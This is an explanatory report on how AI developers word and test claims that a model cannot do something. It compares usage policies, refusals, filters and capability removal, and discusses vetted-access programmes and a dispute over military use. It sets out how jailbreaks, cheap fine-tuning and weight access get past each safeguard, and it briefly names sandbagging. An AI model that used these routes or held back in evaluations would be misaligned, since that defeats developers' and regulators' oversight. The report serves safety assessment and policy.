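# When a developer can credibly claim that an AI model cannot do something

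## What "cannot" means and where a limit can sit

An inability claim is a statement that an AI model lacks a capability. For example, a developer might claim that a model could not break into a computer network even if a skilled person tried hard to make it do so. Developers, journalists and regulators often use "cannot" for something weaker. On June 9, 2026, the American AI company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5. Bloomberg Law reported the launch under the headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but the reporter wrote more accurately in the first sentence that the model would be "blocked from" cybersecurity tasks.

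The model had the capability. Anthropic released it on the same day in a second configuration, Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the launch, both products have the same weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) but different safeguards (any measures that stop or discourage a use of a model). With the safeguards off, the model produced a full working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 221 of 250 attempts on a test version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, succeeded in 22. With the safeguards on, Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so a member of the public who tests it sees roughly Opus 4.8's results.

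One could defend the headline as a description of the product, since a Fable 5 customer does not get what a Mythos 5 customer gets. That defence depends on a second inability claim, about the substitute, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests. This is too strong, because besides its 22 exploits, Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1 percent of the 1,507 known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5.

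The headline also left out how easily other people could get more of the model's capabilities than the public does. Anthropic planned to give some biology researchers Fable 5 with its biology safeguards removed and its cyber safeguards still in place, and removing safeguards requires no retraining. The company also judged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unsafeguarded model's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights. The theft would gain the state much less if the model had never acquired those capabilities. The Hacker News described the launch better, as one model shipped as two products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published that November, still describes the two as one underlying model.

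Anyone who reads that a model "cannot" do something should ask which of four sentences stands behind the word:

- Users may not do it. The developer has a written rule against it, its usage policy.
- The model declines to do it. Training has given the model a habit of turning such requests down, a trained refusal.
- The system blocks it. A separate check, a filter (developers often say "classifier"), stops or reroutes the request.
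- The model does not know how to do it. The capability is missing from the weights.

Only the last is an inability claim. Capability here means what a model can do when someone with skill and resources tries to draw it out, whatever the model does by default. A model that consistently declines a request may still be fully capable of carrying it out.

### How developers build and serve a language model

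A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and a large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Developers do not write these numbers by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages by which developers arrive at them.

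Developers first collect a vast amount of text and clean it, removing duplicates and some harmful material. During pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, essentially predicting what comes next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after mistakes to make the next prediction slightly better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, including much that its developer never specifically chose to give it. It can continue a text but has not yet been trained in how to handle requests.

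Later training shapes how the model behaves. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, rewards it for outputs that people rate well and penalises it for others. This stage needs far less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. It changes the same weights that pretraining set, so the finished model's knowledge and behaviour both depend on the same numbers, with no clear division between them.

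A model's weights do nothing on their own, so to serve the model the developer loads them onto its machines and puts software around them, called the wrapper. The wrapper checks the user's account, runs any filters, passes the request to the model and returns the answer. The *International AI Safety Report* separates GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. By the same distinction, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two wrappers. A developer can change a wrapper quickly. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised its system card because it had already changed how one of Fable 5's new filters behaved.

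Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People who run these open-weight models choose their own wrapper, or use almost none.

### Where each of the four limits sits

A usage policy restricts customers through contracts and the threat of losing an account, but it has no effect on what the model computes. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using its Claude models to develop competing ones. With Fable 5, the company added a filter against some of the same conduct, reasoning that a filter also restricts the people most willing to break the terms.

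That filter and the account checks that control who gets Mythos 5 are both in the wrapper. They don't change the model, which is why Anthropic could sell it both with and without them.

A trained refusal sits in the weights, but it leaves the knowledge in place. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its accuracy on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, by the share of openly dangerous requests it complies with. A model that answers 70 percent of the questions correctly and complies with 5 percent of the requests would score 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5 percent. If someone removed the refusals and compliance rose to 95 percent, the score would become 66.5 percent, although the model had learned nothing. In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between the scores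 with and without refusals widened as the models grew, because larger models have more hazardous knowledge for refusals to hold back.

Capability removal also happens in the weights, and a developer can attempt it before or after pretraining. Data filtering, done before, leaves material on a subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Unlearning, done after, is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. Both are meant to support the claim that the model does not know how to do something, but an unlearned model once did know and may retain some of that knowledge. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), in which an industry body describes its member companies' practice, warns that modest further training on small datasets may bring unlearned capabilities back.

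The Forum names two more weaknesses, which also apply to data filtering. A model may piece together a dangerous answer from individually harmless facts, or a user may put the missing knowledge into the prompt. Even a true inability claim is therefore about the model together with whatever a user could plausibly bring to it.

Dombrowski and colleagues and the Forum sort safeguards in nearly the same way as this report, but both list access control instead of usage policies. Access control means the checks a developer uses to enforce its rules about who may use a model. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the kinds of safeguard differ in how much control the developer must keep over where the model runs. Account checks work only if the developer holds the only copy of the model, whereas a model that lacks certain knowledge will lack it on any computer, at least until someone supplies it.

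### What kind of access an attacker has

How well a limit holds depends on what an attacker can access. The *International AI Safety Report* lists seven levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open. Distinguishing three kinds of access is enough to judge a limit.

The most common attack is prompting, in which the attacker types requests into a chat window or sends them from a program, and sees the replies. The attacker usually uses a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

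Some developers also let customers train a model further on their own examples, while the weights stay on the developer's machines. A law firm might use this to teach a model its style, but it also permits a fine-tuning attack, in which someone trains a model further to undo its safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 demonstration in which ten examples, at a cost of under $0.20, were enough to compromise the trained refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. The price will differ for today's models and services, but the case shows that a developer can keep its weights secret and still give outsiders a way to change the behaviour stored in a copy of them.

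Someone who has the model's weights, whether downloaded or stolen, has the widest access. They can prompt the model, train it without the developer's oversight and alter its internal activity as it runs, with none of the developer's filters or account checks in place. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) therefore treats fine-tuning attacks as a threat to closed models that have a training service, and a more serious threat to open-weight models.

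The table shows whether each kind of access lets an attacker past each limit.

| Limit | Prompting | Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Holding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Yes, at the risk of losing the account | Yes, at the same risk | Yes, with no account to lose |
| Filter | Sometimes, with a jailbreak | Sometimes; the filter can stay in place, because the developer still runs the wrapper | Yes; the filter does not come with the weights |
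| Trained refusal | Sometimes, with a jailbreak | Yes, often with little training | Yes, cheaply |
| Unlearning | Sometimes, if knowledge survives or the user supplies it | Often, by training the knowledge back in | Often, and by more methods |
| Data filtering | Only if the user supplies the missing knowledge | Only by teaching the missing knowledge | Only by supplying or teaching the missing knowledge |

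The last column shows why the same safeguards can support a respectable claim about a closed model and almost none about an open-weight one. Once the weights are public, only the safeguards in the two rows on missing knowledge still offer much resistance, and unlearning offers much less than data filtering. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) points out that an attacker who holds one model's weights can use them to develop attacks that work by prompting alone on another model, sometimes an unrelated one. A closed model's resistance to jailbreaks therefore depends partly on which open models are available.

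### Two standards for judging a claim

A claim is verifiable if someone other than the developer could show it to be false. No amount of testing proves that a model lacks a skill, because a better attempt might still draw it out. But an outsider could find a counterexample to a false claim if the claim is precise enough and they have the access needed to test it. Bloomberg's headline, read as a statement about the model, is verifiable in this sense, and it is wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early versions of the model and judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside them.

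A customer who asks a model for an exploit and gets nothing useful back often cannot tell whether the model refused, the system blocked the request, or the model lacked the skill. Anthropic reduces this doubt by telling users of its apps when Fable 5 has handed a request to Opus 4.8. Otherwise, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish, and the *International AI Safety Report* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

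A claim is durable if it survives new attacks, further training and time. A safeguard that withstood every jailbreak known on the day of release may fall to one invented a month later. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards. Over time, the developer of a closed model can repair a filter, but can also loosen it or switch it off, so a claim that rests on the filter holds only as long as the developer maintains it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair or recall copies that have already been downloaded, so a claim about such a model has to hold against every method that anyone devises later.

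A claim can meet one standard and fail the other. Any customer can attack the filter on a public chatbot and publish a success, so the claim that it blocks a class of requests is easy to test, but the developer could change the filter tomorrow. Data filtering tends to be harder to undo and harder for outsiders to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, ranks careful curation and filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model after release. But if the developer keeps both the data and the weights private, outsiders have to take its word for what it left out and can test the result only by prompting. If it publishes the weights, anyone can try to train the missing knowledge back in and report how much effort that took.

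## Writing the claim so that it can be tested

A developer can make a claim that a model cannot do something testable by stating six things in advance: the task; the level of success that counts; the exact model or system; the attacker's skill, budget and access; the other tools the attacker could have used instead; and the period covered. Without these details, no result would count against a claim such as "The model cannot help attack computer networks." If a researcher got the model to find a flaw in a company's web server, the developer could reply that finding a flaw is not an attack, that the researcher is an expert who would have found it anyway, or that the researcher used last month's version.

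"Help attack" could mean anything from drafting a deceptive email to shutting down a power station, so the developer has to specify a narrower task. Even then, a model can partly succeed. Anthropic tests its models with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench divides exploitation into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Whether a model that crashes the program every time but gets no further has succeeded depends on which step the developer specified in the claim.

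Naming the exact model matters because developers often test one version and sell another. Anthropic warned in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its largest human tests of the filters it uses to block help with weapons were run on earlier versions. The deployed filters were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a scale for describing the attacker. A "technical non-expert" is someone like a data analyst, who has some technical skill but little or no security knowledge, and can spend up to $1,000 and several weeks. A "cybersecurity apprentice" has the same money and time but one to three years of professional experience. At the top of the scale, a well-resourced state spends $10 million to $1 billion and works for years. A claim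 that holds against the data analyst may not hold against the state. The scale doesn't cover access to the model, so the claim must also state what kind of access the attacker has.

The baseline determines how much of an attacker's success is attributed to the model. Anthropic counts only the harm that AI adds beyond what attackers could have done with 2023 tools. Fixing the date makes the claim stricter. If the baseline moved forward each year, every developer could truthfully say that its model added little to what its rivals already sold, even as attackers became steadily more capable.

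The last part of the claim is the period it covers. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls the time during which a safety argument applies the "deployment window". It proposes that regulators reassess a system before extending the window, much as they renew certificates in other industries.

### One sentence rewritten four times

With those parts in hand, a developer can turn the vague sentence into four quite different claims, one for each kind of limit. The model and the figures here are invented. The version about a usage policy might run:

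> Throughout 2027, our terms forbid all Model X customers from looking for or exploiting flaws in a network without its owner's permission, and if we find a customer doing so, we close their account within seven days.

A contract that exempts some customers would refute this claim, as would an offending account that the developer knew about and left open on the eighth day. Because the claim concerns only what the developer does, a successful attack carried out with the model would not refute it, and it needs no baseline or description of the attacker's skill.

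A claim about a trained refusal is about the model's behaviour:

> The version of Model X released on 4 January 2027, run without filters, declines at least 990 of 1,000 plainly worded requests for help breaking into a network. An outside laboratory holds the requests.

Suppose a developer claims that its model can answer at most ten questions in a test set when asked plainly. A laboratory can refute this by running the set and counting eleven or more answers. A jailbreak would not refute the claim, which covers only plain requests. If the developer also wants to claim that the model resists jailbreaks, it has to say who tried to jailbreak it, for how long and with what access.

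For a filter, the claim has to describe the whole system as customers meet it:

> From 4 January to 30 June 2027, a technical non-expert who has $1,000 and four weeks and uses Model X through our app will not obtain any working exploit beyond those they could have produced with the tools on sale in December 2026.

The claim is false if even one person it covers obtains the output it rules out. A security expert who obtains that output does not refute the claim, and neither does an engineer inside the company who switches the filter off, because the claim does not cover them. If the developer repairs the filter the day after the claim is refuted, it can make a new claim from that date, but the old one was still false.

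Only the remaining version is an inability claim:

> With every safeguard removed and up to $100,000 of fine-tuning by a skilled team, the version of Model X released on 4 January 2027 does not enable a technical non-expert to find and exploit flaws as well as a cybersecurity apprentice who has only the tools on sale in December 2026.

A trial would refute the claim if non-experts using the stripped-down model did as well as the apprentices. Outsiders can run such a trial on an open-weight model, but they need the developer's help to run it on a closed one. A blocked or declined request is not evidence for or against the claim. Because the claim includes a spending limit, it doesn't cover an attacker with a million dollars.

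Anthropic could have made claims about Claude Fable 5's rules, refusals and filters, but its own exploit tests would have refuted a claim that the model could not exploit vulnerabilities.

### From the claim to the evidence

A well-worded claim still needs an argument that connects it to test results. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and railway industries write safety cases for this purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

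Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use in a safety case. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm given the measures around it, and in a trustworthiness argument, that it could but consistently will not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of an AI adviser that people have good reason to trust. Inability, control and trustworthiness correspond fairly well to missing capability, filters and trained refusals, respectively. Usage policies appear only as an assumption about the setting, for instance that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will obey the terms of service.

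In November 2024 the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* summarizes the template, and Goemans and colleagues present it in full. In their view, it makes explicit an argument that developers already rely on whenever they cite low test scores as a reason to release a model.

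Goemans and colleagues start from the conclusion the developer wants to reach, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and break it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. They first separate known kinds of attack from novel ones. Nobody can list attacks that do not exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the case when one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. This promise is weak for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

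The developer writes risk models for known attacks. Each combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as someone without technical expertise who uses the AI model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer needs to examine only the easiest routes to serious harm, because an AI model that fails at these should also fail at harder ones. But the list of known attacks may be incomplete, partly because governments keep some attack methods secret.

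The developer next chooses proxy tasks, because no one can test a model by having it attack a real power grid. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. The developer also needs to know how people at each skill level score without the model, ideally from an experiment. The template defines "cannot" to mean that the technical non-expert, with the model's help, scores lower than an apprentice does without it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly, and they suggest that outsiders check the choice.

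Finally, the developer runs the evaluation, which can measure how much better people do with the model's help or how well the model does the tasks by itself, with or without human hints. Both kinds of test matter because a skilled attacker might build an automated agent around the model that outperforms a person chatting with it. The developer then has to argue that a low score reflects low ability. The score could also be low because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to draw the ability out, or because the model held back on purpose (sandbagging).

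The template has two limitations that affect how to word a claim. It treats each claim as true or false, although a developer will be more confident of some than of others. It also measures whether the model makes an attacker more skilled, but not whether it lets the same attacker strike a thousand targets instead of ten. A developer could therefore satisfy every step and still release a model that greatly increased the number of attacks.

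The AI Security Institute also warns that confidence in the inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the threshold, even if every score is still below it. When the gap is narrow, the conclusion could be reversed by a small error in the threshold, a proxy task that misses part of the real skill, or a little sandbagging, none of which matters when a model scores far below the threshold. For more capable models, the Institute expects developers to need arguments about safeguards as well.

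### How developers word their claims now

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy known kinds of these weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic has "conservatively treated" earlier, weaker models as having this capability, so it does the same with Opus 5 and applies the matching filters, access controls and security measures.

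A developer that describes a model as "treated as having" a capability accepts the burden of the safeguards without claiming that the model has or lacks the capability. This is reasonable when absence is hard to establish, but it also reduces the incentive to find out whether the capability is there. Anthropic says in the same card that once the protections are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold.

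The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic states that Opus 5 does not cross it, but the evidence for this inability claim is thinner than the wording suggests. Anthropic ran only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming (attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous help) and no trials with human participants. On a test of designing RNA sequences and predicting their properties, Opus 5's average score beat those of at least three-quarters of the 57 human specialists who had taken it. Across the automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 or slightly better.

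The denial therefore rests on other evidence that Opus 5 is the weaker of the two models. Anthropic gave each model $10,000 and 24 hours to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein and ignore a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. The first time listed, it gave up on part of the goal and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other attempt, it got stuck checking its own work and delivered nothing. This is useful evidence about long projects, but it comes from two attempts and compares Opus 5 with another model instead of with the CB-2 threshold. In June, Anthropic had called its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". If that judgment was wrong, Opus 5 could be somewhat weaker than Mythos 5 and still reach the threshold.

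The wording for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is more direct. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for that judgment and noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of was the RNA task, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, before releasing Mythos 5.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) follows a similar pattern. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. OpenAI treats Astra as High as a precaution, though laboratory studies may change that conclusion. Astra exceeded OpenAI's chosen score on three of four tests, but one of those results depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent, below the expert baseline of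 80 percent. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. That figure is an upper limit, since Astra might have got some of the refused questions wrong, but the raw score doesn't distinguish a trained refusal from a lack of knowledge.

OpenAI concludes that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical" in biology, the level at which a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat or do all the engineering without people. Astra fell below the threshold on all four tests, in one case scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI describes these thresholds as preliminary, and it set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The Institute's warning about scores near a threshold applies here. OpenAI also calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model could do with more effort or better tools.

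On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level a model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working exploits for them without human help. By September 3, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. "Cannot rule out" had meant that the argument that Astra was below the threshold had failed, but that OpenAI did not yet have enough evidence to say Astra had reached it.

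### A prediction about inability arguments

In 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported a forecast by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Lawrence Chan of METR, which evaluates AI models, expected developers to move from saying a model cannot do dangerous things to saying it cannot do them while people are watching it very closely.

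Shlegeris was right about the lower thresholds. By May 2025, Anthropic was describing safeguards for models when it could not rule out that they would significantly help people with basic scientific training who wanted such weapons. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely on safeguards at that level. In cybersecurity, OpenAI no longer argues that its models lack the dangerous capability, even at its highest threshold.

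Developers still claim that their models fall short of the higher biological thresholds and cannot automate AI research, but the evidence for these claims has changed. Anthropic used to give its models a set of research tasks as "rule-out" tests, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 beat the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, and Anthropic says the set no longer shows that the model falls short. Anthropic still denies that Opus 5 has crossed its threshold for automating research, relying mainly on its staff's experience that the model is not close to replacing them and on measures of its research pace that it publishes only in part. These may be good reasons for Anthropic to believe the claim, but they give outsiders much less to test than failed tasks did.

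### A legal standard for "cannot"

European data protection law already has a test for one claim of this type, a developer's claim that nobody can get personal data out of a model trained on such data. If the claim is true, the model counts as anonymous, and the General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to operating it unless that involves other personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's national data protection authorities, set out the test in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), at the request of the Irish authority.

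A model must pass both parts of the test. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities judge this by "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. They consider the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information an attacker might have, the cost and time involved, and the technology available.

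That list includes most parts of a testable claim, but the EDPB counts the attacker's other resources against the developer. Outside information that would help someone identify a person weakens a claim of anonymity, whereas good alternative tools strengthen a claim that a model adds little to an attacker's abilities. The EDPB also requires the likelihood to be insignificant for every individual whose data went into training, not just on average.

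The EDPB also distinguishes filters, which restrict a model's outputs, from the model itself. Filters may make it harder to obtain personal data by asking the model for it, but they may do nothing to stop someone with direct access to the model, and authorities have to consider that access too. Authorities may demand more testing of a publicly available model than of one that only a company's employees can reach. Passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. The developer has a legal duty to demonstrate compliance, and an authority may find that it has failed in that duty if the authority cannot confirm from the documentation that the measures worked.

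## Claims that rest on usage policies and access rules

A usage policy gives a developer grounds to close a customer's account or to sue, but it doesn't change the model. The strongest claim it supports is that the developer forbids a use, looks for it in a stated way, and closes the accounts of customers it catches. A developer that says "our terms forbid hacking" also has to say which customers' terms it means, because developers write different policies for different customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, Anthropic's policy for defence work was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations.

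### From identifying customers to closing accounts

To enforce a policy, a developer has to know who its customers are, keep records of what they do, spot breaches in those records and cut off the people responsible. A forbidden use can continue if any of these steps fails.

An access rule is only as reliable as the developer's check on who is using the model, and an email address and a payment card reveal little about that. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

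Better checks on the account holder solve only part of the problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that people also reach models through company tools, automated agents and other firms' platforms. The developer's customer is then the company that runs the tool, and the developer may never have checked the person behind a given request. A reseller can exploit this by opening accounts in its own name and selling access to people the developer has banned. Someone who steals a password or an API key (the code a program uses to log in) gets the same access as whoever passed the check.

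Missing records are another weak point. Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which Anthropic does not store their inputs or outputs except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. But if the classifiers miss a breach and someone works out months later what to look for, there may be no conversation left to read. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes an alternative the company is introducing, which stores the records in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. How much this helps will depend on whether a customer under suspicion can delete or withhold them.

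Even with full records, violations of a usage policy are hard to recognise in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders make much the same requests. A request to find flaws in a program could come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to break into it. An attacker can also spread a project over several accounts so that none of them looks suspicious.

Closing an account doesn't recover what the customer has already obtained, and they may return under another name. A developer can sue only someone it can identify and a court can reach. Enforcement can also be expensive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

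Amodei added that Anthropic had shut down cyberattacks, sponsored by the same party, that tried to abuse Claude. Reports like this show that a developer enforces its rules, and others can learn from them what attackers attempt. They don't show how much misuse the developer missed. If a developer reports closing 1,000 accounts in a year, there could have been 1,100 abusive accounts or 100,000. If the figure doubles the next year, the cause could be more abuse, better detection or a stricter rule. A developer could learn more by paying testers to break its policy from ordinary-looking accounts. It could then publish the share of violations its staff caught, although this would measure only the kinds of misuse the testers thought of.

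### Giving vetted customers more access

A filter strict enough to stop attackers also hinders professional network defenders. Developers have responded with tiered access, in which customers who pass extra checks are blocked less often. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

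In June, Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. By autumn it had opened later Mythos models to a much wider group through the three-tier scheme described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
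| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Testing firms applying for Red Team Access must supply evidence such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. The usage policy still applies in full, and every tier forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data.

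A claim in June that only a few organisations could use a Mythos model was out of date within months, even though the June model's capabilities had not changed. An individual on an ordinary paid plan can now use a Mythos model, though they would face more blocks than a professional attack team would.

Several of the programme's rules deal with the failures described above. To limit the damage from stolen keys, Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15 it will not accept long-lived keys. If an organisation on one of the two higher tiers exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic's own systems can enforce rules like these, but for others, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic asks the organisation to attest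 that it complies, which is weaker evidence.

The programme has strict rules against resale. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients. Under the approved arrangement for services, the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only the finished work. Anthropic can remove a firm for serving clients without approval, but only if it notices. For this reason, the programme requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data. However, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal use, so some customers with fewer blocks also leave fewer records.

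Identity checks confirm who someone is but poorly predict what they will do. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company also considers whether an applicant might pass the capabilities on, could be compelled to give others access, or mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber. It started in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April OpenAI added tiers for people willing to prove that they are defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Since September 1, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device or go back to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. This makes it much harder to take over an account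 remotely, but a verified member can still enter someone else's requests.

With checks like these, a developer can claim that it gives a capability only to people who passed them, but not that nobody else benefits from it.

### Licences on open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can attach a licence with the same prohibitions as a usage policy, but it loses the means of enforcing them. People can copy the files and share them, so the developer has no complete list of users. The model runs on the users' computers, so the developer receives no records of use and has no accounts to close. It may learn of a breach from a news story or a careless announcement, and it can then sue if it knows who was responsible.

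Licence terms probably influence large companies, which have lawyers and want to protect their reputations. The risk of being sued for breaching a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime. The developer can truthfully say that it has not permitted a use, but it has little basis for saying that the use does not happen.

### The dispute over military use of Claude

A developer can give up nearly as much control over a closed model when a powerful customer runs the model on its own systems. In March 2025 the US Department of Defense began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security work. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court called these terms "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them, and it could not see the Department's prompts or the risk scores that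 a monitoring tool gave each prompt.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

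The government argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that a supplier with its own rules might fail it during an operation. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war, and accused the company of demanding an approval role in operational decisions. Michael later explained that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the prohibitions.

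Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation. He argued that current AI is too unreliable to select and attack targets without a human, and that surveillance law has not caught up with the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

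The courts have split. On August 27 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply to the point about remote access, which was that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version and the Department can't keep using models "trapped in amber". The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open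 in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely.

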